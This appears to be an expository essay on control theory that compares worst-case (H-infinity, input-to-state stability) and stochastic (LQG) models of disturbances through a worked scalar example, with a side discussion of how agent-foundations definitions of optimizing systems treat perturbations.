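# Worst-case and stochastic models of the disturbances an agent faces

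## What a disturbance model says about an agent's environment

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with holding a changing system near a desired condition, such as a room at 20 degrees or an aircraft at its assigned altitude. The plant is the part of the world that engineers want to steer, and the controller is the rule that turns observations into actions. The controller acts on the plant and then observes the results, forming a loop called feedback. Anything else that moves the plant, such as a gust of wind or an open window, is a disturbance. O'Reilly's *Common Feedback Architectures* separates load disturbances, which arise in the plant, from measurement noise, which comes from imperfect sensors. A load disturbance pushes the plant's state off target, while measurement noise only gives the controller a wrong reading of that state.

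A disturbance model is a general description of the disturbances a controller may face, which its builder needs because nobody can list them all in advance. Under a worst-case model, any disturbance in a given class may occur, and the builder judges the controller by the most harmful case. Under a stochastic model, disturbances follow a probability distribution, and the builder judges the controller by an average or a probability. The two models often lead to different controllers for the same plant. The choice also matters outside engineering, because any person, firm or program that tries to keep some part of the world near a target faces the same problem.

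### One plant and one controller

The simplest plant that shows the difference has a state x that is a single number, the distance from the target (positive on one side, negative on the other). It changes according to

dx/dt = u + w

where u is the agent's action and w is the disturbance. If the agent does nothing, the plant has no tendency to return and simply accumulates whatever pushes arrive. The agent observes x exactly and pushes back in proportion, u = −kx, with a positive constant k that engineers call the gain. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −kx + w.

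The agent's loss is the integral over time of x² + u², where x² penalizes being off target and u² penalizes effort. Since u = −kx, the loss per unit of time is (1 + k²)x². A high gain k brings the state back quickly but uses more effort for each unit of error, so the design problem is to choose k.

If a single kick moves the state to x0 and nothing disturbs it afterwards, then x(t) = exp(−kt)x0 and the total cost is x0²(1 + k²)/(2k). This is smallest at k = 1, so an agent that expected only isolated kicks would choose that gain.

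### Three choices in any disturbance model

A disturbance model specifies which disturbances are possible, who or what determines which ones occur, and how to summarize their effects. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

For the plant above, a designer might allow only isolated kicks, any push whose size never exceeds some limit, any push with finite total energy (the integral of w² over time), or white noise, a random push that has no memory from one instant to the next and equal average power at every frequency. A constant push of size 1 stays within a size limit of 1, but its energy grows for as long as it lasts. A short jolt can exceed any size limit while carrying very little energy. White noise has neither a finite peak nor finite total energy. Engineers learn these distinctions early in their training. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum,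 1990) covers norms, the measures of how large a signal is, in the chapter directly after the introduction.

The designer also has to decide what information the disturbance can depend on. The weather doesn't depend on what a thermostat does, and control theorists call such a disturbance oblivious. An adaptive disturbance responds to the agent's state, actions or policy. Suppose that the push always points away from the target and grows with the error, w = cx. The closed loop becomes dx/dt = −(k − c)x. With c = 1.5, the error grows without limit for the agent with k = 1 but still returns to zero for the agent with k = 2. In this plant, someone choosing the disturbance who knew k and the starting state could compute the whole path beforehand and would gain nothing by watching the agent, unless the agent randomizes or learns. The simulated flight controller in *H2/H∞ Control for Stochastic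 Differential Systems with Partial Observation* (2026) faces a disturbance computed from the controller's own estimate of the state. This strategy comes from treating the disturbance and the controller as players in a differential game.

The same agent's error in the same noise can be summarized in several ways. Suppose the gain k is 2 and white noise of unit intensity acts on the plant. In the long run, the state x is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.25. The probability that x is more than one unit from the target at a given moment is about 4.6 percent. The maximum error is infinite for every gain, because given enough time x will cross any bound, so no gain would satisfy a designer who required a finite maximum.

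A designer can also change which effects enter the sum. H-infinity control, the standard worst-case method, limits the energy of a cost variable built from the state and the action. *Stochastic Robust Linear W-infinity Control via Dynamic Output Feedback* (2026) argues that this neglects how fast the cost variable changes, and penalizes the rate of change as well.

### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability, or ISS, is a guarantee of the maximum kind. For the running example it follows from the solution of the closed loop,

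x(t) = exp(−kt)x0 + ∫ exp(−k(t − s)) w(s) ds,

with the integral running from 0 to t. Putting the largest size of w in place of w(s) gives

|x(t)| ≤ exp(−kt)|x0| + (largest |w|)/k.

The influence of the starting point dies away, and what is left is a distance proportional to the largest push. Take k = 2, a start 10 units from the target and pushes no larger than 1. After three units of time the state lies within about 0.53 of the target, and the bound then settles towards 0.5. It holds whoever picks w and whatever they know, provided that they respect the size limit. (The state-dependent push w = cx escapes the bound only because it grows without limit along with the error.)

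Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) to extend this kind of estimate to nonlinear plants. *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* replaces the two terms with general functions: one that increases with the starting distance and fades with time, and one that increases with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. ISS requires only that such functions exist, whatever their exact values. Every positive k meets this requirement, because a linear plant that returns to its target when undisturbed automatically satisfies an ISS bound. ISS alone therefore gives no reason to prefer k = 5 to k = 1. The bound also ignores effort, and it keeps improving as k grows.

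For nonlinear plants the property is harder to get. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the example

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w.

With w = 0 this is the running example with k = 1, and the state returns to zero from any starting point. With a constant push w = 1, the right-hand side becomes x² − x + 1, which is never below 3/4, and a state that starts at the target reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. The state can grow without bound even if the push fades to zero. For example, if w = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, then x(t) = √(2t + 2).

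A designer can cause this by accident. Sontag takes the plant dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u and the controller u = −2x/(x² + 1), which cancels the nonlinearity and leaves dx/dt = −x. This works until a disturbance d is added to the action, which turns the loop into the bad example above. Adding a further −x to the controller gives dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d. The cubic term then outgrows the disturbance term at large x, so the loop is ISS. Both controllers drive the state to zero when there are no disturbances, so testing without them would not reveal that the first controller is fragile. Sontag proved that for plants in which the action enters linearly, if some feedback stabilizes the plant, then a modified feedback makes it ISS against disturbances to the action.

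### Two figures for the same controller

To choose k, the agent needs numbers. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) follows the usual division, which pairs average performance with white noise (H2 control, closely related to LQG control) and worst-case performance with disturbances of bounded energy (H-infinity control). Both problems can use the same cost function. For example, *Control and Estimation Co-Design via Envelope-Theorem Gradients* (2026) puts the same weights on the state and the action in its H-infinity problem as in its stochastic problem.

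Take white noise of intensity σ², the variance that the accumulated push gains per unit of time. Over a short interval dt, feedback changes x² by −2kx² dt, and the noise adds σ² dt on average. There is also a cross term, the product of x and the noise, which averages to zero because the noise does not depend on x. (If the source of the disturbance could see x, this step would fail.) In the steady state the two changes balance, so the average of x² is σ²/(2k), and

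average cost per unit of time = σ² × (1 + k²)/(2k).

The factor is the same as for a single kick because white noise is a continual series of small independent kicks whose costs add up on average.

For the worst case, start at x = 0 and let w be any disturbance with finite energy. The closed loop gives w = dx/dt + kx. Squaring this and integrating over all time turns the energy of w into a sum of three terms: the integral of (dx/dt)², k times the final value of x², and k² times the integral of x². The first two cannot be negative, so the integral of x² is at most the energy of w divided by k². Multiplying by 1 + k² gives

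total cost ≤ (1 + 1/k²) × (energy of w).

No smaller constant works. Under a steady push w held for a long time, the state settles at w/k and the ratio of cost to energy approaches the limit. With k = 1 the limit is 2, and the ratio is 1.8 for a push that lasts 10 units of time and 1.98 for one that lasts 100. H-infinity designers call the square root of the limit the attenuation level, written γ.

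These figures are the squares of two standard measures of a linear system, the H2 norm and the H-infinity norm. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, explains the H2 norm in terms of the steady-state variance of the output under white noise, and the H-infinity norm as the largest root-mean-square gain from disturbance to output.

| Gain k | Average cost under white noise, per unit of intensity | Worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy | Resting distance under a constant push of size 1 |
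|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.04 | 0.2 |

Under white noise the best gain is k = 1, and raising it to 5 makes the cost 2.6 times as high. Under the worst case a higher k is always better, since the worst-case figure falls towards 1 without reaching it. The match between the two columns at k = 2 has no meaning, because the white-noise column gives cost per unit of time and the worst-case column gives total cost per unit of disturbance energy.

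If the disturbance is a pure oscillation at frequency ω, in radians per unit of time, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is (1 + k²)/(ω² + k²), which explains the disagreement. At ω = 1 the ratio is 1 whatever the gain. A higher gain lowers the cost of slower oscillations. It raises the cost of faster ones, because the agent wastes effort countering pushes that would soon have cancelled themselves out. At ω = 3 the ratio is 0.2 for k = 1 and about 0.76 for k = 5. White noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, whereas the most harmful disturbance of bounded energy is as slow as it can be. So an agent choosing between the columns is largely judging how slow the pushes will be, and it could often check that judgment against past data.

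A stochastic model therefore need not lead to a low gain. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the push is +1 or −1, and the push then stays constant forever. This is a valid probability distribution, and the average cost per unit of time is 1 + 1/k², the same as in the worst case. A worst-case model need not lead to a high gain either. If the agent minimizes the highest momentary cost that a unit of disturbance energy can cause, instead of the total cost, the quantity to minimize is (1 + k²)/(2k), which is again lowest at k = 1. Sontag's survey of ISS sorts the classical guarantees by how they measure the disturbance and the response. H-infinity bounds go from energy to energy, H2 bounds go from energy to peak, and ISS generalizes the bounds from peak to peak.

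### Which perturbations count in an optimizing system

Theorists face the same choices when they try to define an agent or an optimizer. *Agent foundations* is research into what agents are in mathematical terms. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated research statement from that field, there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The statement presents this gap as important because it traces the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to strongly optimize their environment.

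The best-known proposal, Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), treats agent and environment as one closed physical system. It is an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so "despite perturbations". A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, and so is a building crew together with its site and materials. Billiard balls on a table are not, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint offers this as an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's approach, which is based on how improbable the final outcome was (others express this in bits).

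Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system and by how large a perturbation it can absorb. He does not specify who chooses the perturbations, whether they continue, or whether they respond to the system. His examples are mostly single displacements, such as overwriting a variable in a running program with a debugger, removing walls from a half-built house at night, and moving a ball in a valley. His closest example to a lasting disturbance is a barrier across the valley that a robot has to lift the ball over, and nobody moves the barrier in response to the robot.

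A review posted under the essay calls the phrase about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a perturbation must keep converging. This is true of a single displacement, which only gives the system a new starting point, but it can fail under a sustained push. In Sontag's example the basin is the entire line, so no displacement can move the state out of it, yet a constant push drives the state to infinity. So the phrase adds something to the definition only if perturbations include sustained ones, and Flint does not say whether they do.

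In the running example, which agents count as robust depends on the disturbance model. The agents with k = 1, 2 and 5 are equally robust to single displacements on Flint's measure, because each recovers from a displacement of any size along the only dimension there is. Suppose instead that the target set is all states within 0.3 of zero and that any lasting push up to size 1 is allowed. The agent with k = 5 ends up within 0.2 of zero and qualifies, but the agent with k = 2 fails because a constant push of size 1 holds it at 0.5. Under white noise, none of the agents stays in the set permanently, so one could only grade them by the share of time they spend there, a probability that Flint's definition doesn't include.

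A commenter on the essay recalled, without being sure of the source, that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished types of perturbation, including random and adversarial ones, and counted a system as more agentic the more types it could withstand. This would at least make the disturbance model part of the definition of agency. It does not settle how to compare a system that withstands heavy noise but fails against a weak opponent with one that does the reverse.

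Opponents also cause trouble in a case from Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Someone plays Go quite well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them, unnoticed, and will take over if they falter. Removing the player would raise the chance of a win, so a definition that tests an agent by removing it would count the player as optimizing to lose. Filan thinks that Flint's definition sensibly counts the player as optimizing to win, but adds that this may hold only against a weaker opponent. This is a large caveat because the opponent's moves are the perturbations, and a strong opponent picks each one after seeing the board. The same player with the same skill may or may not count as an optimizer, depending on the opponent.

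## The disturbance as an opponent: H-infinity control

The worst-case figures in the previous section came from fixing a gain and then bounding the cost under any disturbance of finite energy. H-infinity control instead chooses the gain to make that bound small. Engineers arrived at the method through both frequency-response design and game theory, which lead to the same equations.

### Designing without statistics

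The frequency-response work began with George Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). Designers at the time often minimized the average squared response to a disturbance, assuming they knew its power spectrum (how its power is spread over frequencies). Zames pointed out that in many practical problems a designer knows only that the spectrum belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance is often a narrow band of sound somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. He therefore wanted to judge a feedback design by the most it amplifies any disturbance in the set.

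The worst-case figures for the running example are bounds of this kind. They require only that w has finite energy, with no assumptions about its mean, variance or independence, so they hold even if the designer misjudges how often gusts occur.

Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, state the aim more broadly as acceptable performance for a family of plants under various disturbances. LQG design instead assumes the unknown inputs have Gaussian statistics.

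Considering a family of plants matters because the designer's model of the plant is always somewhat wrong. Suppose the real plant is dx/dt = ax + u + w, and the designer left out the drift ax. The designer would see the drift as an extra push, but it depends on the state, so it cannot behave like independent noise. The white-noise calculation relied on the product of x and the push averaging to zero, but here that product is ax², which does not average to zero.

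With a = 0.5 and white noise of unit intensity, the average cost for k = 1 is 2.0 instead of the 1.0 that the designer computed. For k = 2 it is about 1.67 instead of 1.25, so k = 2 is now the better controller. A designer who knew a would choose k of about 1.62, with an average cost of about 1.62, so the higher gain is a hedge against not knowing a. A drift with a = 1.5 is the push w = 1.5x from the previous section, which only the agent with k = 2 could withstand.

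### The small-gain reading of the bound

A bound on cost per unit of disturbance energy also gives a size of modelling error that the agent can tolerate. When k = 2, the total cost is at most 1.25 times the energy of w. Suppose the modelling error produces a push whose energy is never more than a fraction f of the total cost, the integral of x² + u². If the system starts from rest, the cost is then at most 1.25f times itself. When f is below 0.8, this is possible only if the cost is zero, so the error cannot sustain itself through the feedback loop.

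If there is also an outside disturbance, the square root of the combined disturbance's energy is at most the sum of the square roots of the energies of the model error and the outside disturbance. For f = 0.2, the total cost is then at most 5 times the energy of the outside disturbance, compared with 1.25 times for a perfect model.

Engineers call this a small-gain argument. Zames assumes the general version for the systems he studies, which is that a closed feedback loop is stable if the operator in it is stable and has a gain below 1.

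The limit of 0.8 is exact in this example. Suppose the actuator delivers only a fifth of the action the agent orders, and the plant drifts away from the target at a rate of 0.4x. The modelling error is then 0.4x − 0.8u, and its squared coefficients sum to 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. When u = −2x, the plant receives −0.4x, which the drift cancels exactly, so the state never returns to the target. The corresponding limit is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 0.96 for k = 5.

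Zames models plant uncertainty as a ball of possible plants around a nominal one and shows that this uncertainty reduces how much feedback can suppress disturbances. Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, measure both the response to disturbances and the robustness to plant errors with the same kind of H-infinity norm, which is a large part of the method's appeal. LQG design does not guarantee robustness to plant errors once the controller has to estimate the state, as Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978.

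### Setting up the game

In the 1960s several researchers tried to design controllers by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game. They took the name "minimax controller" from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. According to Başar and Bernhard, these attempts did not produce sufficiently general methods because the theory of differential games (games played continuously in time) was still at an early stage, especially in its treatment of what each player knows.

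The game for the running example has two players. The agent chooses u, the opponent chooses w, and the score is

J = ∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt.

The agent wants J to be small and the opponent wants it to be large. The opponent can choose a disturbance of any size, but each unit of disturbance energy subtracts γ² from J. If the agent can keep J at or below zero for every disturbance when the system starts at rest, its total cost is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, which is what attenuation level γ means.

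Let V(x) be the score that results from state x when both sides play well. Over a short time dt the players add (x² + u² − γ²w²)dt to the score, and V changes by V′(x)(u + w)dt. With no time limit, V depends only on the state, so under best play these two amounts must cancel:

0 = min over u, max over w of [x² + u² − γ²w² + V′(x)(u + w)].

This is the Isaacs equation. For a given V′ the agent's best action is u = −V′/2, and the opponent's best push is w = V′/(2γ²). Putting both back gives

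x² − (V′)²/4 + (V′)²/(4γ²) = 0.

Since the cost is quadratic, try V = Px², so that V′ = 2Px. Dividing by x² leaves the Riccati equation of the game,

1 − P² + P²/γ² = 0, so P = γ/√(γ² − 1).

The policies are u = −Px for the agent and w = Px/γ² for the opponent. With γ² = 4/3 they are u = −2x and w = 1.5x. So the push that destabilized the k = 1 agent is also the best policy for an opponent penalized 4/3 per unit of energy.

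The equation also has a negative root, but only the positive root gives a controller that stabilizes the plant. The choice is harder in nonlinear problems because the Isaacs equation for a game with no time limit generally has infinitely many solutions. Xiao and Başar (2003), in *Optimal Control of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems over an Infinite Horizon*, find the relevant one by solving a game of finite duration, which has a unique solution, and then lengthening the game. In the running example, the finite game with time τ left gives P tanh(τ/P), which rises towards P as τ grows.

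### Checking the saddle point

One identity confirms the whole solution. Complete the squares in u and w, use the Riccati equation, and integrate from 0 to T:

∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt = Px(0)² − Px(T)² + ∫ (u + Px)² dt − γ² ∫ (w − Px/γ²)² dt.

If the agent plays u = −Px from x(0) = 0, the first and third terms on the right vanish and the other two cannot be positive. The agent's total cost is therefore at most γ² times the energy of w, for any w. Xiao and Başar prove the guarantee the same way in their nonlinear setting, using a squared term that is subtracted from the score.

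The two policies form a saddle point, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. If the state starts at distance 1 and γ² = 4/3, it decays as exp(−t/2) when both sides play these policies. The agent's cost is then 5 and the opponent uses 2.25 units of energy, so the score is 5 − (4/3) × 2.25 = 2, which is P. If the opponent stops pushing, the score falls to 1.25. If the agent switches to k = 3 while the opponent keeps to w = 1.5x, the score rises to about 2.33.

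An agent with k = 1 seems to break the rule. Against w = 1.5x its error grows forever, but the score falls towards minus infinity because the penalty on the opponent's energy grows faster than the agent's loss. This happens because the score doesn't penalize the agent for the final state, which leaves the term −Px(T)² in the identity. Adding a final penalty of Px(T)² cancels that term, and the agent's penalty for deviating is then exactly the integral of (u + Px)². The bound on the agent's loss holds even without the final penalty.

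### The price of energy

The number γ² sets the opponent's penalty per unit of disturbance energy. When γ² is large, the opponent hardly pushes and the agent can almost ignore it. As γ² falls, the opponent pushes harder and the agent's gain has to rise.

| Price γ² | Agent's gain P | Opponent's push | Worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy | Average cost under white noise, per unit of intensity |
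|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.29x | 1.75 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71x | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 4/3 | 2 | 1.5x | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25/24 | 5 | 4.8x | 1.04 | 2.60 |

Every worst-case figure in the fourth column is below the value of γ² in the first. The game guarantees a cost of at most γ² per unit of disturbance energy, but the resulting controller has a worst case of 2 − 1/γ², which is always smaller when γ is above 1. At γ² = 4/3, the guaranteed bound is about 1.33 and the actual worst case is 1.25. Designers usually accept this gap because controllers that keep the worst case below a given γ² are easier to characterize than the best possible controller. To get close to the best, they lower γ in steps until no solution exists.

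For this plant that happens at γ = 1, where the Riccati equation reduces to 1 = 0 and the gain becomes infinite. If a steady push w lasts a long time, the agent must push back with an average force of −w or the state grows without bound. That force alone uses as much energy as the push, so no controller can guarantee a ratio below 1, even one that knows the whole push in advance.

The penalty γ² on the opponent's energy can be lower in a short game. At γ² = 0.5, P satisfies dP/dτ = 1 + P², where τ is the time left to play. The solution is tan τ, which becomes infinite at τ ≈ 1.57. In any game longer than that, the opponent can increase its net gain without limit, even after the penalty of 0.5 per unit of energy. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) treats plants that switch at random between regimes. It first derives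 a lower limit on γ, because an H-infinity optimal controller may not exist if γ is too small.

The same game applies to nonlinear plants. The designer requires the ratio of cost to disturbance energy to be at most γ² over every finite period, as in *H∞ Inverse Optimal Attitude Tracking on the Special Orthogonal Group SO(3)* (2021), which controls the orientation of rotating bodies. Xiao and Başar work through dx/dt = (u + w)x, where the action and the disturbance both have less effect near the target. With the same cost as in the running example, the value is 2P|x| and the controller is u = −P|x|, with the same P = γ/√(γ² − 1) and the same limit γ > 1. The value has a corner at zero, so it does not satisfy the Isaacs equation there in the ordinary sense, and the proofs need a generalized notion of solution.

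### Order of moves and information

The player who moves second in a game can usually respond to the first player's move, so the order of moves can change the outcome. Consider a one-round game with final state u + w, where the agent chooses u to minimize the loss (u + w)² + u² and the opponent chooses w between −1 and 1 to maximize it. If the agent moves first, its best action is u = 0, the opponent chooses w = 1 or w = −1, and the loss is 1. If the opponent moves first, it makes the same choice, but the agent responds with u = −w/2 and the loss is 0.5.

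Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025), in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, find a similar gap in a steady-state example with two state variables. The cost is 1.31 when the agent commits first and 0.48 when it can respond to the disturbance.

H-infinity control replaces the limit on w with a penalty on its size. In the single-round game, the part of the score that depends on w becomes (u + w)² − γ²w². If γ² is above 1, this has a finite maximum over w for every u, and the score under best play is 0 whichever side moves first. If γ² is between 0.5 and 1, the score is still 0 when the agent sees w before choosing u, but an opponent that moves second can make the score as large as it likes. A large enough γ² therefore removes the advantage of moving second, and the smallest γ² for which a solution exists depends on which side moves second.

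The continuous game is simpler. In the Isaacs equation, the agent's terms are u² + 2Pxu and the opponent's are −γ²w² + 2Pxw. No term contains the product of u and w, so each side's best choice at a given moment is the same whether or not it knows the other's, a property called Isaacs' condition. When it holds, the two orders of play give the same result and a saddle point exists, as *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) sets out for a general class of linear systems. Xiao and Başar use the condition to replace their original problem, in which the controller commits to a rule first, with an easier one in which the opponent commits first.

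The same independence explains why an agent that observes the state x exactly gains little from also observing the disturbance w. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989) show in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* that if a controller with access to both x and w can keep the closed-loop H∞ norm below a given γ, so can one that uses only x.

The agent's worst-case guarantee is weaker when it cannot measure the state exactly. Suppose it measures x + v, and the opponent chooses both the measurement error v and the push w, with a penalty of γ² times the energy of each. Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller can keep the worst-case gain below γ exactly when a control Riccati equation has a suitable solution X, an estimation Riccati equation has a suitable solution Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is smaller than γ².

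In the running example the two equations are identical, so X and Y both equal P. The third condition becomes P² < γ², which means γ² > 2. The best guarantee therefore worsens from 1 to 2 units of cost per unit of disturbance energy, and the high gains at the bottom of the table are no longer available.

The estimator in the resulting controller also differs from the one in LQG control. At γ² = 4 it follows

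dx̂/dt = u + 0.29x̂ + 1.73(y − x̂),

where x̂ is the estimate and y the measurement. The term 0.29x̂ is the push that the opponent would make if the estimate were correct. An LQG design with equal noise in the plant and the sensor has no such term and corrects its estimate with a gain of 1. Because the controller prepares for the opponent's best push, it depends on how disturbances enter the plant. The H2 gain from state to action does not.

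### Limits on energy and limits on size

H-infinity control limits or penalizes the total energy of the disturbance, whereas the ISS bound in the previous section limits its size at each moment. With a size limit of 1, the opponent can push in one direction forever and hold the k = 5 agent 0.2 from its target. With one unit of energy in total, it can force the same agent about 0.32 away, but only once, by building up its push exponentially to a peak of about 3.2. The energy is then used up, and the state returns toward the target.

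The energy bound still applies to pushes that never stop, because it holds over every finite period. A constant push of size 1 lasting 100 units of time has energy 100, so the k = 2 agent's total cost is at most 125.

The best controller changes if the opponent has a fixed total energy instead of a penalty on each unit it uses. Under a penalty of γ² per unit, an opponent starting from state x uses x²P³/(2γ⁴) units of energy, which is 2.25x² when γ² = 4/3. An agent that knows how much energy the opponent has left can therefore find the penalty at which the opponent would use exactly that amount, and apply the matching gain. With 4.8 units of energy left, the gain is about 1.15 when the agent is 10 units from the target, 2 at 1.46 units and 5 at 0.29 units. Far from the target, the opponent's remaining energy is small compared with the error, so the agent can head back almost as if nothing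 would disturb it.

Against a disturbance with limited energy, the best controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost is nonlinear. Textbook H-infinity theory mostly assumes that the plant starts at the target, which hides this. Mannini and colleagues solve the finite-duration problem in discrete time for every starting state. In a region around the target, the linear H-infinity controller is optimal. Outside that region, the optimal action depends nonlinearly on the state and the energy limit. Far from the target, the optimal controller approaches the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimizes the same cost with no disturbance.

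In one of their examples, the next state is x + u + w, with two steps to play and one unit of energy, and the linear region is all states within √3 (about 1.73) of the target. In another, the region contains only the target, as it does in the running example. In the running example, the H-infinity gain is 0.4 and the regulator's gain is 0.1, and the H-infinity gain is right only at the target. The order of moves matters inside the linear region but not outside it, where the game has a saddle point.

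*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (2026) solves the problem for every starting state, using a recursion that Başar and Bernhard derived for a plant starting at the target. The controller depends nonlinearly on the current state and on the opponent's remaining energy, as in the calculation above.

The measured gains from using the nonlinear controller are modest. Mannini and colleagues simulate two scalar plants for 12,000 steps, solving the problem again at each step. In one, the cost is temporarily 8 percent lower than with standard H-infinity control, but the advantage disappears once the state settles into the linear region. In the other, disturbances keep driving the state out of that region, and the 8 percent reduction persists. These simulations use the worst disturbance whenever the state is outside the region and random values inside it, so they do not show how much the controller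 would reduce the cost under ordinary noise. An engineer would also rarely know how much energy a disturbance such as the weather has left.

### If there is no opponent

Mannini and colleagues concede that in actual use the controller simply applies its rule and does not play a game against the disturbance. This is the main objection to the approach. Wind does not respond to an aircraft's position by pushing it further off course, and an agent that prepares for such a wind gives up some performance every day. The last two columns of the table above show this trade-off for the running example. A later section reports engineers' measurements of it on benchmark plants with more realistic dynamics.

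The objection is partly mistaken, because the slow, steady push that does the most harm from a standing start needs no knowledge of the agent. A constant headwind or a badly calibrated actuator can produce it. Unmodelled drift produces the policy w = 1.5x, which looks malicious but requires no intent. The agent is guarding against persistent disturbances and errors in its own model, both of which are common. An opponent with its own goals is a different case, because it may not want to maximize the agent's cost.

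The designer can also choose a higher γ. Setting γ² = 4 raises the average cost under white noise by about 1 percent and cuts the worst-case cost from 2 to 1.75. At γ² = 2 the average cost rises by 6 percent and the worst-case cost falls to 1.5. The average cost is flat near its minimum, so a small move away from the white-noise optimum barely raises it, while the worst-case cost starts falling right away. Doyle and colleagues note that their controller approaches the H2 controller, which is the white-noise design, as γ tends to infinity, and *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) makes the corresponding observation for nonlinear plants.

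The other reply is to change the class of disturbances. An engineer who believes that slow pushes are weak can put a frequency weight on the disturbance, so that the opponent has to spend more energy to push slowly. Suppose the weight multiplies the power of the opponent's signal by ω²/(ω² + a²) at frequency ω, which leaves fast pushes alone and shrinks those much slower than a. The cost per unit of the opponent's energy is then

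(1 + k²)ω² / ((ω² + k²)(ω² + a²)),

and its largest value over all frequencies is (1 + k²)/(k + a)². Among controllers of the form u = −kx, this is smallest at k = 1/a. With a = 1 the worst-case designer chooses k = 1, exactly the gain that is best under white noise. With a = 0.5 the choice is k = 2, and as a approaches zero the gain grows without limit, as it did without a weight.

Doyle and colleagues treat such weights as part of the plant, so the same two Riccati equations solve the weighted problem. Their controller has as many state variables as this enlarged plant, so each weight makes it more complicated.

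The method used weights from the start. Zames places the disturbance at the output, so that the agent sees and cares about y = x + d and plays u = −ky. In the running example, y then responds to an oscillation of frequency ω with a gain of ω/√(ω² + k²). This approaches 1 at high frequencies whatever k is, because no controller can react to very fast changes. The unweighted worst case is therefore the same for every controller, and Zames calls the unweighted measure useless for comparing them. If the weight divides a disturbance of frequency ω by √(ω² + 1), the largest gain becomes 1/(k + 1), which differs between controllers, and the designer can make it as small as desired by increasing k. This agrees with his general result for plants that don't at first respond in the wrong direction.

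Having to choose weights weakens the claim that the method needs no statistics. In the running example, the parameter a completely determines the gain, so the result depends on the designer's judgment about how much of the disturbance is slow. This is a weaker assumption than a full probability distribution, because the bound still holds for every signal the weight allows. But an engineer with enough data to choose the weight well often has enough to estimate a noise spectrum too.

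## The disturbance as noise: LQG control and stochastic stability

Good records of past disturbances may let an engineer estimate a full probability distribution, rather than only weight frequencies. The agent can then minimize its average cost instead of preparing for the worst case.

The usual argument for modeling disturbances as Gaussian noise is that many of them are the sum of a large number of small, unrelated causes. Thousands of eddies push on an aircraft's wing, and thousands of customers switch appliances on and off in a power grid. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent causes is approximately Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions, as long as none of them dominates.

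In the running example, dx/dt = u + w, suppose that 100 small kicks arrive per unit of time, and each moves the state by 0.1 in a direction decided by a fair coin. The variance of their total is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the kicks behave much like white noise of unit intensity. The total lies between −2 and 2 more than 95 percent of the time. All 100 kicks could push the same way and move the state by 10, but the probability is below 2 in 10³⁰, too small to be worth preparing for.

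Most of this argument depends on independence. If the correlation between any two kicks is 0.1 instead of zero, the variance of the total is 10.9 instead of 1, because the small correlations add up over all the pairs. An engineer who models many small causes as noise therefore needs evidence that they are unrelated.

The agent can often get this evidence itself. In the running example it observes x exactly and knows its own actions, so it can subtract their effect and recover the push. From 800 independent samples it can estimate the noise intensity with a standard error of about 5 percent. It can also check whether successive samples are correlated.

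Suppose the push has variance 1 and its correlation with its own past fades to 1/e after one unit of time. The controller with the lowest average cost is then u = −x − w/2, which cancels half of the current push because the push will probably last a little longer. Its average cost is 0.75 per unit of time, compared with 1.0 for u = −x, 0.83 for the best rule of the form u = −kx (with k about 2.4), and 0.87 for a cautious k = 5.

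### LQG control

The initials LQG stand for a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Take white noise of intensity σ² and an agent that observes x exactly. Let λ be the lowest achievable average cost per unit of time, and let V(x) be the extra future cost of starting at x instead of at the target. Under the best action the two satisfy

λ = min over u of [x² + u² + V′(x)u + (σ²/2)V″(x)].

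The last term is the average effect of the noise. A random displacement is as likely to go up as down, but it raises the average of a function that curves upward. In the H-infinity game, the opponent's choice of w took the place of this term.

If V = Sx², the best action is u = −Sx, and the equation becomes λ = x²(1 − S²) + σ²S. This can hold for every x only if S = 1, so the controller is u = −x and the average cost is σ². Comparing proportional rules in the first section gave the same gain, but the equation also shows that no other rule, linear or not, has a lower average cost. The noise intensity affects the cost but not the gain.

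Usually the agent doesn't observe the state exactly. Suppose that it measures y = x + v, where v is white noise of intensity r. Feeding y straight back would require infinite effort on average, because white noise has infinite variance at any instant. The agent instead uses a Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate x̂ and corrects it in proportion to the surprise in each measurement:

dx̂/dt = u + L(y − x̂).

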